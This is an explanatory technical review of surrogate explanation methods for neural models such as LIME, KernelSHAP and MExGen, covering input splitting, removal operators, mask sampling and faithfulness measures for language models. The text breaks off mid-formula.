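# Surrogate explanations of neural models: how they are built, how their faithfulness is measured, and whether the measures hold for large language models

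## What a surrogate explanation is, and what makes one faithful

A surrogate explanation uses a second, much simpler model to explain one output of a machine-learning model. The simple model, or surrogate, imitates the original on inputs similar to the one being explained, and a person reads from it how much each part of that input mattered. The method is "black-box", meaning that it uses only the original model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or inner activations. The same procedure therefore applies to image classifiers, text classifiers and, with some additions, large language models.

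Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that returns the probability that a sentence is favourable, returns 0.80 for "The film was not bad". One way to find out which words that probability depends on is to delete words and run the model again. Say the probability drops to 0.10 without "not", to 0.40 without "bad", and to 0.50 without either. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.) The leave-one-out method scores each word by the drop when only that word is deleted, which gives "not" 0.70 and "bad" 0.40. These scores add up to 1.10, but deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.30. The effect of each word depends on the other, which is called an interaction, and leave-one-out counts the shared part twice. Surrogate methods find the set of scores that best fits the results of many deletions together.

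### The basic procedure

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME splits the input into units, which for text are words. A mask is a vector with a one for each unit kept and a zero for each unit removed. LIME draws a few thousand masks at random and turns each one into text by dropping the words marked zero. The black-box model returns a probability for each altered text. LIME then fits a linear regression that predicts those probabilities from the masks, giving more weight to texts close to the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution score, which is positive if the word pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down.

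In symbols, the explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, restricted to the probability of one class, and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models. The surrogate takes a mask $z'$ as its input, where $f$ takes the altered text $z$ that the mask stands for. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the closer $z$ lies to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ under those weights, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity. For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues used the weighted squared error,

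$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Their penalty is blunt: $\Omega$ is zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. Solving that exactly is intractable, so LIME picks $K$ units with the Lasso, a regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and refits those $K$ by least squares. Running the black-box model can take up most of the time. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop, while one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

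If "not" and "bad" are the only units in the film sentence, there are four masks. When all four have equal weight, the best linear fit has an intercept of 0.30, a coefficient of 0.30 for "not" and a coefficient of exactly zero for "bad". The coefficient for "bad" is zero because the word lowers the output by 0.40 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.40 when "not" is present. The fit misses each of the four true outputs by 0.20. If $\sigma$ shrinks until the mask with both words missing has almost no weight, the coefficients for "not" and "bad" move to 0.70 and 0.40, their leave-one-out scores. Since the classifier is the same in both cases, an attribution score has a definite meaning only together with the altered inputs used to compute it and their weights.

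### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME leaves the weights to the user's judgement. A rival approach derives them from a rule for sharing out credit. Imagine adding the units to an empty input one by one, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when unit $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$, a notion from cooperative game theory, is the average of that change over all possible orders:

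$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $U$ is the set of all $M$ units and $f(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ remain. In the film sentence "not" changes the output by −0.10 if it comes first and by +0.70 if it comes after "bad", so its Shapley value is 0.30. For "bad" the two changes are −0.40 and +0.40, and its value is zero. The values sum to 0.30, the gap between the full sentence and the sentence without either word.

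Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that only one additive explanation, which uses Shapley values as its scores, has three properties they wanted. Local accuracy requires the scores, plus a baseline, to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a score of zero for anything absent from the input. Consistency requires that a unit's score not fall if its contribution grows or stays the same in every context. LIME with its hand-picked settings violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

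The theorem determines how to divide credit once someone has decided to give each unit a single number, but it does not show that single numbers describe the model well. A reader who sees a zero beside "bad" would probably not guess that deleting the word halves the probability.

Exact computation needs the model's output on all $2^M$ masks, more than a billion for a sentence of thirty words. Lundberg and Lee's practical contribution was KernelSHAP, which obtains the same values from LIME's regression. They proved that the solution is the set of Shapley values if the penalty $\Omega$ is zero, the loss is squared error, and a mask that keeps $k$ of the $M$ units has the weight

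$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. Among the other masks, the weight is largest for those that keep or drop a single unit. With 15 units, such a mask has weight 1/15, while a mask that keeps seven has weight 1/25,740. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall with distance from the original and never rise again. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) explains that drawing masks in proportion to the Shapley weights and running an unweighted regression solves the same problem as weighting the regression. KernelSHAP returns an estimate when it uses a sample of masks instead of all of them.

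### One family, several decompositions

Explaining a network through a simpler model of its outputs is older than both methods. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) described TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. Because the network can label any input, TREPAN can generate extra examples wherever the tree needs them. Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which tree and network agree, and measured 94.1% on heart-disease data, 95.9% on congressional votes, 92.4% on protein-coding DNA and 85.7% on DNA promoters. The promoter tree matched the true labels 87.6% of the time, more often than it matched the network, so a surrogate's accuracy on the task does not show that it imitates the network well.

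In the terms of *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), TREPAN is a global mimic because it produces one tree for the whole network, while LIME is a local surrogate because it fits a new model for each prediction. Both are post-hoc, meaning they use a separate model to explain the original model's predictions. LIME also added an interpretable representation, a list of which units of the input are present or absent, which extended the approach to text and images.

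In an early example of what a surrogate explanation can reveal, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

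LIME became so widely used that people took it for the whole approach. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy* (the name stands for "build LIME yourself"), objected that it is one configuration of a modular family, and they divided the family into three parts:

- Interpretable data representation: how to turn the input into units, and how to turn a mask back into an input.
- Data sampling: which altered inputs around the original to query.
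- Explanation generation: which simple model to fit to the results, and how.

The division extends an earlier one in Henin and Le Métayer's *Towards a Generic Framework for Black-box Explanation Methods (Extended Version)*, which has two components, "Sampling" and "Generation". Sokol and colleagues added the representation. They argue that it should be a separate module because its defects are otherwise blamed on something else. For example, on tabular data, LIME sorts numbers into bins and cannot recover the original number from a bin, so it draws a random one. Earlier researchers had noticed that LIME's explanations were unstable but had not traced the instability to this step.

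The modules can be separated in code, but a choice in one limits the others. Text has to be sampled by masking parts of the original, since random strings of characters would be meaningless. A linear surrogate gives only one importance score per unit, while a small decision tree gives conditions, such as "favourable if 'not' and 'bad' are both present", and could have fitted the film sentence without error.

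Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, cut the field differently. They noticed that a great many methods, with or without a surrogate, simulate the absence of features and record what happens. Three choices then determine a method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. They placed 26 existing methods in this scheme and built more than 60 new ones by recombining the choices. A few of their entries show the range:

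| Method | How features are removed | Behaviour analysed | Summary of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set to zero | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| LIME, for images | Set to default values | One prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Averaged over values from the data | One prediction | Shapley values |
| Permutation test | Averaged over values from the data | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |

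The two schemes only partly overlap. Covert and colleagues take the features as given, so only bLIMEy covers how to split an input, which matters a good deal for text. bLIMEy also makes choosing the masks a separate module, while Covert and colleagues include it in their "summary". However, they make explicit which quantity the explanation is about, which Sokol and colleagues treat as a detail of fitting the surrogate. For a classifier, that quantity is usually the probability of one class. A model that writes a paragraph has no such obvious number, so someone has to choose one.

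Later surveys follow the same outline. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) divide LIME into four steps: feature generation, sample generation, feature attribution and display of the result. They group LIME's known problems under locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and warn that fixing one problem can worsen another.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

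With so many possible configurations, a user needs some way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and it is easy to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The header words in the newsgroup example look absurd as reasons, but the classifier may actually rely on them, in which case the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful, because a judge who sees such an explanation of a recidivism prediction may be worse off than one who sees none.

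They conclude that faithfulness should be measured without human judgement, human-provided labels of the right answer, or the performance of people who use the explanations. Performance could mislead if, for example, a system highlighted random content words when the model was correct and random punctuation when it was wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

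Jacovi and Goldberg also propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, which can be as small as a single input. They reject the yes-or-no question of whether a method is faithful because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will be wrong on some input. Researchers had already found such counterexamples for one method after another, and Jacovi and Goldberg considered this effort unproductive. Judging by degree suits surrogates well, since a linear model might fit closely around one sentence and badly around the next.

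### Imitating outputs and describing reasoning

The two founding uses of "faithful" differ. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to how the model *behaves* near the input, while Jacovi and Goldberg call one faithful if it reflects how the model *reasons*. The claim that a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs is much weaker than the claim that it describes the process behind them, but people often treat good evidence for the weaker claim as evidence for the stronger one.

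Jacovi and Goldberg identify a premise that would close the gap, the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They say existing evaluations take this for granted, but taken literally it is false. Two sentiment classifiers can agree on every input, fragments included, even if one has a rule that reverses the force of a word after "not" and the other uses an enormous table of phrases and their scores. LIME or KernelSHAP, run with the same masks, will return identical scores for both. Because these methods use only inputs and outputs, no number of further queries will distinguish the rule from the table.

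*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes input–output methods as statistically underspecified, because several different explanations can account equally well for the same behaviour. It proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate for a declared set of queries, with the class of admissible explanations and the measure of error also declared. LIME fits this form, with masked inputs as the queries, sparse linear models as the class, and weighted squared error as the measure. Restricting the class, for instance to linear models, may leave only one best explanation. But that explanation is unique because of the restriction, and there is no more reason to think it describes the network's computation than to think the best explanation from another class does.

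A black-box method can test how well a surrogate imitates the model by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's real outputs on masks held back from fitting. This measure is called surrogate fidelity. The method can also test the individual scores by removing the highest-ranked words and measuring the change in the output. Both tests concern what the output depended on, and without evidence from inside the network, a surrogate explanation can be called faithful only in that sense.

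Such tests can provide evidence against an explanation of a model's reasoning, but they cannot prove it correct. In the film example, KernelSHAP's surrogate predicts 0.80 for "The film was not", but the classifier returns 0.40. This error shows that the classifier does not add up separate word effects. If the prediction had been right, the classifier could still have been using either the rule or the table. Even the result on how well the surrogate imitates the classifier applies only to the altered inputs tested, and the classifier may never have been trained on fragments like "The film was not".

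## Splitting the input into parts and removing them

The first of bLIMEy's three modules consists of two maps. One splits the input into a list of units, and the other turns a mask over those units back into an input that the black-box model can process. For "The film was not bad", the units could be the five words, and the mask (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) would become "The film was bad".

Sokol and colleagues require this correspondence to be one-to-one, so that each input has one mask and each mask leads back to one input. If a mask can turn into several different inputs, the black-box model may return a different output for each, and no surrogate, however flexible, can predict them all from the same row of ones and zeros. At best it predicts their average, and in a small sample the average depends on which inputs were randomly drawn. A second run of the explainer then gives different scores, although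 neither the model nor the input has changed.

### Numbers in bins

Sokol and colleagues illustrate the problem with a point that has two numerical features, $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 2$. LIME first divides $x_1$ into three bins (below 2, from 2 to 7, and 7 or above) and $x_2$ into two (below 0, and 0 or above). With one entry for each bin, the point becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), because 4 lies in the middle bin of $x_1$ and 2 in the upper bin of $x_2$.

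LIME then drops every entry that is zero for the explained point. Only "$x_1$ is between 2 and 7" and "$x_2$ is 0 or above" remain, so the explained point becomes (1, 1). Each sampled point gets a one where it shares a bin with the explained point and a zero where it does not. For example, (8, 3) becomes (0, 1) and (1, −5) becomes (0, 0). The coefficient of $x_1$ therefore measures the effect of having $x_1$ between 2 and 7 instead of outside that range, and does not distinguish between values within it, such as 4 and 5.

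The randomness enters when LIME converts the bins of a sampled point back into numbers. For each bin, LIME fits a normal distribution to the data there, cuts it off at the bin's edges and draws a value from it. If a classifier returns 0.9 when $x_1$ is below 5 and 0.2 otherwise, a sampled point with the mask (1, 1) may have $x_1 = 3$ or $x_1 = 6$, so the same mask can come with an output of 0.9 or 0.2. The mask does not record the drawn number, so a user who inspects only the masks and the coefficients will not see where the variation comes from.

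Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out a further random step. A zero for $x_1$ covers both "below 2" and "7 or above", so converting a mask back into data requires picking one of those bins before drawing a number. Merging the bins also loses information. If the classifier returns one class for low values of $x_1$ and another for high ones, the surrogate cannot represent the difference. Sokol and Flach also object to LIME's use of one set of bins for every point in a dataset, which they liken to reusing the regions of one picture on unrelated pictures. They prefer bins that follow the classifier's decision boundary near the explained point, which a decision tree can learn from the classifier's outputs.

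For tables, an explanation method can easily avoid the return map by drawing the numbers first, querying the classifier on them, and then converting them to bins. The sampler alone must then keep the points close to the original. This isn't possible for text and images, so their explanations depend on a good return map.

A unique inverse is not enough, however. Covert and colleagues add a condition on what removal has to achieve. Let $F(x, S)$ be the output for input $x$ when only the units in $S$ remain. They require

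$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ and } x' \text{ agree on } S.$$

Once a unit is removed, its original value must have no further effect. LIME for tabular data also fails this test because it replaces a removed value with one from any bin except the original, so the replacement still depends on the original value.

### Image regions

For images, the units are usually super-pixels, which are regions of adjacent, similar pixels. An algorithm finds them, often by following edges, and they need not match anything a person would name. Once the user fixes a fill colour, each mask gives exactly one picture, so the one-to-one requirement holds, although filling a region may remove very little of its information.

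LIME by default fills a removed region with the region's mean colour. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they filled every region but one with its mean colour, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it was 9%. A plain or out-of-focus region barely changes when it is filled with its mean colour, and where the regions follow the edges of objects, the differences between neighbouring fills still show the dog's outline. Smaller regions make this worse because their colours are more uniform. Black hides more, but it represents missing content only if the classifier does not associate black with any class, and it leaves visible edges around the remaining regions.

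Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, object that such patchworks look nothing like the pictures a model was trained on. They instead blurred the regions to be removed, added noise to them or changed their contrast. They compared the explanation of a clean picture with that of a distorted copy. Under LIME's usual distance measure, the two explanations were at least as close when the treatment of the regions matched the distortion. This is evidence of stability, but a region at half its contrast still shows its object, and Covert and colleagues note that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. A score from blurred regions measures the classifier's sensitivity to blur, which may differ a good deal from the effect of removing the object.

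### Words, phrases and sentences

LIME's default unit for text is the distinct word, so if "good" appears ten times in a document, removing it deletes all ten instances, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) explains. "Good" then receives a single score, even if it is praise in one sentence and part of "not good" in another. Treating each position as a unit separates the two uses but makes the mask longer. Removing one "good" may also change the model's output little while nine others remain, so leave-one-out may give all ten a score near zero.

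The size of the units also affects the explanation. If "not bad" in the film sentence is treated as one unit, removing it lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, so its score is 0.30, and a linear surrogate fits both outputs exactly. The surrogate no longer has to express the interaction between "not" and "bad", which it could not do when each word was a separate unit. The explanation is more accurate but less detailed, because it doesn't show that "bad" without "not" would lower the probability.

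With long inputs, small units also take a lot of computation and are hard to read. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with MExGen, a framework for explaining generated text such as summaries and answers. MExGen can divide an input into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. If the input consists of several retrieved documents, those can be the largest units. Many other tools use the model's own tokens, which are often fragments of words and can be too small for a reader to interpret.

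Sentences and words are easy to find, but phrases need some grammar. MExGen obtains them from a dependency parse, a tree in which each word hangs from the word it modifies or completes, with the main verb usually at the root. The procedure has two passes:

1. Starting at the root, the algorithm measures each branch of the tree. A branch within the maximum length, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues set to ten tokens without punctuation, becomes a phrase. The algorithm splits a longer branch in the same way, starting from the word at its top. The top word of every tree it splits becomes a phrase of its own.
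2. This leaves many stray single words, so the algorithm puts noun phrases back together and joins certain single words to a neighbour. "To" joins "the store", and in "Alice and Bob" the word "and" joins "Bob". A single word cannot join a neighbour if the result would exceed the maximum length.

Merging reduces the number of units, which makes the explanation easier to read and takes less computation. But splitting by grammar does not guarantee that interacting words end up in the same phrase. In the film sentence, "not" and "bad" both depend on "was", so the initial split separates them and only the merging rules can rejoin them.

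A user can also exclude parts of the input from scoring, such as punctuation, the question in a question-answering task, or a fixed string like "Context:". *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text, does not remove the tokens of the chat template. The excluded parts stay in every query, so the scores measure what the other units contribute given those parts.

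MExGen first scores the sentences of a long document, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of sentences and smaller units. This takes far fewer queries than scoring every word, because the number of queries its algorithms need is proportional to the number of units. For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, scoring all 800 words would take 8,000 queries at ten queries per unit, the setting Monteiro Paes and colleagues use for their variant of LIME. Scoring the 40 sentences takes 400 queries, and scoring 39 sentences plus the 20 words of the top one takes another 590, for a total of 990.

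For summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues rescaled the sentence scores to lie between −1 and 1, then split at most three sentences whose absolute scores exceeded a threshold. The threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the model and the algorithm. For questions about a single paragraph, they split only the top sentence. Scoring sentences before splitting them saves computation. It also lets readers stop at the sentence scores or choose which sentences to split, which is useful because it is rarely clear beforehand how much detail they need.

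MExGen can miss important words because its detailed scores depend on the coarse ones. A sentence with two words that strongly push the output in opposite directions can score near zero, and MExGen would then not score its parts separately. A sentence whose content is repeated elsewhere may also score low, because the model can still use the copy.

### Ways to remove text

Sokol and Flach considered text easier than images in one respect, because a text classifier accepts inputs of any length, so a word can be deleted without putting anything in its place. But deletion is one of several removal operators, and each gives the score a different meaning.

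| Removal operator | The film sentence without "not" | What the score measures | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film was bad | The change when the text lacks the word | Fragments, or a fluent sentence with another meaning |
| Placeholder | The film was [MASK] bad | The change when some unknown word stands there | The placeholder may have an effect of its own |
| Neutral baseline | A fixed vector replaces the vector for "not" | The difference from a chosen reference input | The reference may be unfamiliar to the model |
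| Infill by a language model | The film was very bad | The change when a word that suits the context stands there | The fill can restore the removed meaning |
| Infill from other texts | The film was train bad | The change when an unrelated word stands there | Incoherent text, with possible stray signals |

Deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning as well as remove information. Without "not", the film sentence becomes "The film was bad", an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, and a good classifier should return a low probability for it. The leave-one-out score of 0.70 for "not" therefore measures the contrast between two statements. Deletion can also leave a fragment. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which becomes "gorgeous seductive" if only the two highest-scoring words remain.

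Deletion also moves the later words to new positions and may change how the tokenizer splits the text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both effects by keeping the token in place and changing the attention mask, a setting inside the model, so that no position can use that token. This requires access to the model's internals, which a black-box method does not have.

Replacing a removed word with a placeholder hides the word but keeps the input's length and the positions of the other words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version of LIME that replaces all occurrences of a removed word with the token for unknown words, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues deleted the words. Two studies can therefore report LIME scores for the same sentence but measure different things. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention both [MASK] and text from a language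 model as possible replacements, but do not compare them.

A neutral baseline is a reference input that is supposed to carry no evidence either way. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the real input, is not a black-box method, but it also requires choosing a baseline. The usual criterion is that the model's output at the baseline should be close to zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) applied this criterion to sequences made up entirely of [MASK] or entirely of padding, the token that fills out short texts to a common length. At 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for [MASK] and 1.12 for padding. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so even [MASK] met the criterion only in longer sequences. The criterion is also rather weak, because a strange input could produce an output near zero even if the model does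 not treat it as empty.

Infill replaces the removed words with other words. Covert and colleagues give two idealised versions, in which $x_S$ stands for the kept units and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the removed ones:

$$F_{\text{cond}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad F_{\text{marg}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional version averages the output over fills that tend to occur with the kept words, and a language model can approximate it by filling the gaps. The marginal version draws the fill without regard to the kept words, much like taking words from other texts. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

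Using a language model to fill in removed words can give a positive score to a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier's output for "a delicious meal" depends only on "delicious". When "delicious" is removed, the presence of "meal" makes the language model more likely to put it back, so "meal" gets a positive score. The language model can also hide the importance of a word by replacing it with a near-synonym, which barely changes the output. In both cases, the explanation mixes the language model's behaviour with the classifier's.

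Basu and Chakraborty replace the removed words with words from other examples in the same dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. In their example, deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive" and infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an". The sentiment model returns 0.78 for the full text, 0.72 after deletion and 0.61 after infill. Infill preserves the length, but its string is hardly more natural than the one deletion leaves, although they present infill as closer to normal input. They acknowledge that every operator produces inputs the model was not trained on and that label signals can get past the filter. Switching between infill and deletion changed one of their faithfulness results by 44 percentage points.

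Random infill also brings back the problem Sokol and colleagues found in LIME's bins, because one mask can again produce many inputs. Averaging the outputs over many fills brings each mask closer to the single stable value the formulas above require, but it multiplies the number of queries.

### Why a mask token may mean nothing to a decoder

Whether a placeholder can represent the absence of part of the input depends on how the model was trained. BERT is an encoder, a network that processes the words on both sides of each position together. Its pre-training replaces a small share of the words with [MASK], and the network learns to predict them from the rest, so [MASK] comes to represent a hidden word to be predicted.

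A decoder-only model, the design behind most chat systems, learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and its training text has no masked positions. Its vocabulary may not include a mask token, in which case the tokenizer splits "[MASK]" into ordinary tokens and the model processes them as literal text. If a researcher adds a new mask vector instead, that vector is untrained, so its effect on the output is arbitrary.

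*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes models trained with masks from models that generate one token after another. It uses [MASK] as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked positions throughout the text. According to the paper, models that generate one token after another have no such trained baseline, and zero vectors and padding are outside their training distribution. Basu and Chakraborty found that masking gave degenerate outputs in such models, so they used mask tokens only with encoders.

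There is no consensus on what should replace the removed parts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token chosen for each language model, as in "He is a [MASK] hand", and claims that this removes the word's meaning without introducing out-of-distribution artefacts. It argues that zero and average values add artificial signals, such as black or grey patches in an image. That is a good reason to avoid those values, but it does not show that a decoder treats a mask token as missing information. *Tracing the Evidence* instead replaces question tokens with padding when testing explanations.

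Even a model trained on mask tokens can perform worse when its input contains many of them. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) appended extra masks to the input of LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Performance fell by up to 23 percentage points for the base version and 27 for the instruction-tuned version. Appending repeated dots instead lowered performance by at most 3 and 10 points. In Dream, another diffusion model, masks and dots had similar effects. The experiment added masks to a complete text and did not replace any words, so the result applies only loosely to explanations. Still, a surrogate method that removes half the words of a long document would insert far more masks than an encoder like BERT usually encounters in pre-training.

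The structure of a decoder offers one way to avoid placeholders, because its prediction at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point. *Progressive Inference* (2024) therefore treats a classifier's intermediate prediction after, say, the third word as its prediction for a text in which all later words are masked. A single pass yields a prediction for every prefix of the text. The method needs access to those intermediate predictions, and it covers only a few of the possible masks. For the film sentence, it provides five of the 32, and none of them keeps "bad" while removing "not", the combination that shows how the two words interact.

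## Choosing which altered inputs to query

After splitting the input into units and choosing a removal operator, an explanation method still has to decide which masks to try. The probability distribution from which it draws them, the neighbourhood distribution, determines what "local" means in a local explanation. Let $P(z')$ be the probability of drawing the mask $z'$, and $\pi(z')$ the weight that the regression gives it. With unlimited queries and no penalty, the scores $w$ of a linear surrogate are the solution of

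$$\min_{w_0,\,w} \; \sum_{z'} P(z')\,\pi(z')\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - w^\top z'\big)^2.$$

The scores depend only on the product $P(z')\,\pi(z')$, so any method can build its weights into the sampling, as KernelSHAP can, and get the same scores. This saves queries, because a mask with a weight of 0.02 requires as many queries as one with a weight of 0.98.

### Sampling values and sampling masks

For a table of numbers, an explanation method can draw new values directly instead of using masks, for example from a normal distribution. Published accounts disagree about where LIME centres this distribution. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) puts the centre at the explained point, while *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) puts it at the mean of the whole dataset. In both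 accounts, LIME relies on distance weights to make the surrogate local. Sokol and colleagues add that LIME takes the distribution's spread from the whole dataset, so many sampled points lie far from the explained point.

The sample also has to include points for which the black-box model gives different outputs, because a surrogate has nothing to fit if the output is the same everywhere. Sokol and colleagues used each of several samplers to draw 150 points around one flower in the Iris dataset. They warn that some samplers have trouble reaching the nearest decision boundary when the explained point lies deep inside one class.

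Text and images have to be altered by masking parts of them, because random changes to characters or pixels produce noise. Masked samples are local to the original only in a weak sense. Sokol and colleagues regard them as local by construction, whatever distribution the masks are drawn from, because every sample consists of parts of the original. But masking "The film was not bad" can leave the single word "film", while it can never produce "The film was not good", which most people would call a close neighbour. How much an altered text differs from the original depends on how many units the mask removes.

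### Four ways to draw masks

LIME for text first draws the number of words to remove, $s$, with equal probability from 1 to $d$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words. It then picks $s$ words at random. As *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* shows, the cosine distance between a mask and the full text depends only on the share of words removed, so the weight is

$$\psi(s/d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

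where the bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. With ten words, the weight is 0.98 if one is missing, 0.50 if five are missing and 0.02 if nine are.

KernelSHAP uses the Shapley weights. Since there are $\binom{M}{k}$ masks that keep $k$ of the $M$ units, their weights add up to

$$\binom{M}{k}\,\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{k\,(M-k)}.$$

For ten units this total is 1 when the masks keep one or nine units, and 0.36 when they keep five.

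*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest sampling rule. The method traces a language model's statement back to sentences in the documents the model was given. It decides whether to keep each sentence by a fair coin toss, so every subset of the $d$ sentences has the same probability, $2^{-d}$. It does not weight the altered inputs by their distance from the original.

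C-LIME, the variant of LIME in MExGen, stays much closer to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues remove at most $K$ units at once, with $K = 3$ in most of their experiments and $K = 2$ for sentences in short paragraphs. Each number of removed units from 0 to $K$ has the same total weight, $1/(K+1)$, which the masks of that size share equally. (The survey by Knab and colleagues lists an unrelated method with the same name.)

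The table below gives the share of the total weight, $P(z')\,\pi(z')$, that each scheme puts on masks of different sizes when there are ten units. The KernelSHAP row leaves out the full and empty masks, which its surrogate must match exactly. The last column shows how these weights affect scores when two of ten sentences state the same fact and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. It gives the score of each of these two sentences, computed with unlimited queries and no penalty.

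| Scheme | Keeps 8–10 units | Keeps 3–7 units | Keeps 0–2 units | Score of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for text | 42% | 56% | 2% | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP | 31% | 39% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Uniform subsets (ContextCite) | 5% | 89% | 5% | 0.50 |
| C-LIME, $K = 3$ | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.15 |

Leave-one-out would give both copies of the fact a score of zero, because the output changes only when both are missing. Masks that remove both have 2% of the weight in C-LIME but 25% under uniform sampling. Each score is correct for its own neighbourhood. C-LIME's low score is a reasonable measure of what small edits would do, but it is misleading about whether the model uses the fact. With four copies and $K = 3$, no mask would remove them all, so every copy would score zero.

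Wide neighbourhoods have the opposite problem. KernelSHAP puts almost a third of its weight on texts with only one or two units left, and a model's output on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it treats whole documents. Uniform sampling rarely produces such fragments, but for a long document it also rarely produces texts close to the original. With 98 sentences, about 97% of the masks keep between 39 and 59 of them, so ContextCite's scores describe what a sentence adds to a text when about half of the others are missing.

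L-SHAP, MExGen's variant of Shapley values, defines closeness by position in the text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score a unit by comparing the output with and without it, while also removing up to two of the units within two places on either side. This can detect the interaction between "not" and "bad" in the film sentence, but not one between a question in the first paragraph and its answer in the last.

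### Why two runs disagree

An explainer can give different scores for the same input and model because each run draws different masks. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on one picture, using a different random seed each time and 16,384 samples per run. The Jaccard index of the two explanations, a measure of overlap that is 1 when they agree completely, was below 0.4. For two lists of the five most important regions, that would mean at most two regions in common.

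The disagreement comes from the part of the model's behaviour that the surrogate cannot express. If the output were exactly a sum of separate effects, eleven suitable masks would be enough to recover the scores of ten units, and every run would agree. If it isn't, each sampled mask adds some misfit, and the scores depend on which masks happened to come up. For uniform masks, the standard error of a score is roughly

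$$\frac{2r}{\sqrt{n}},$$

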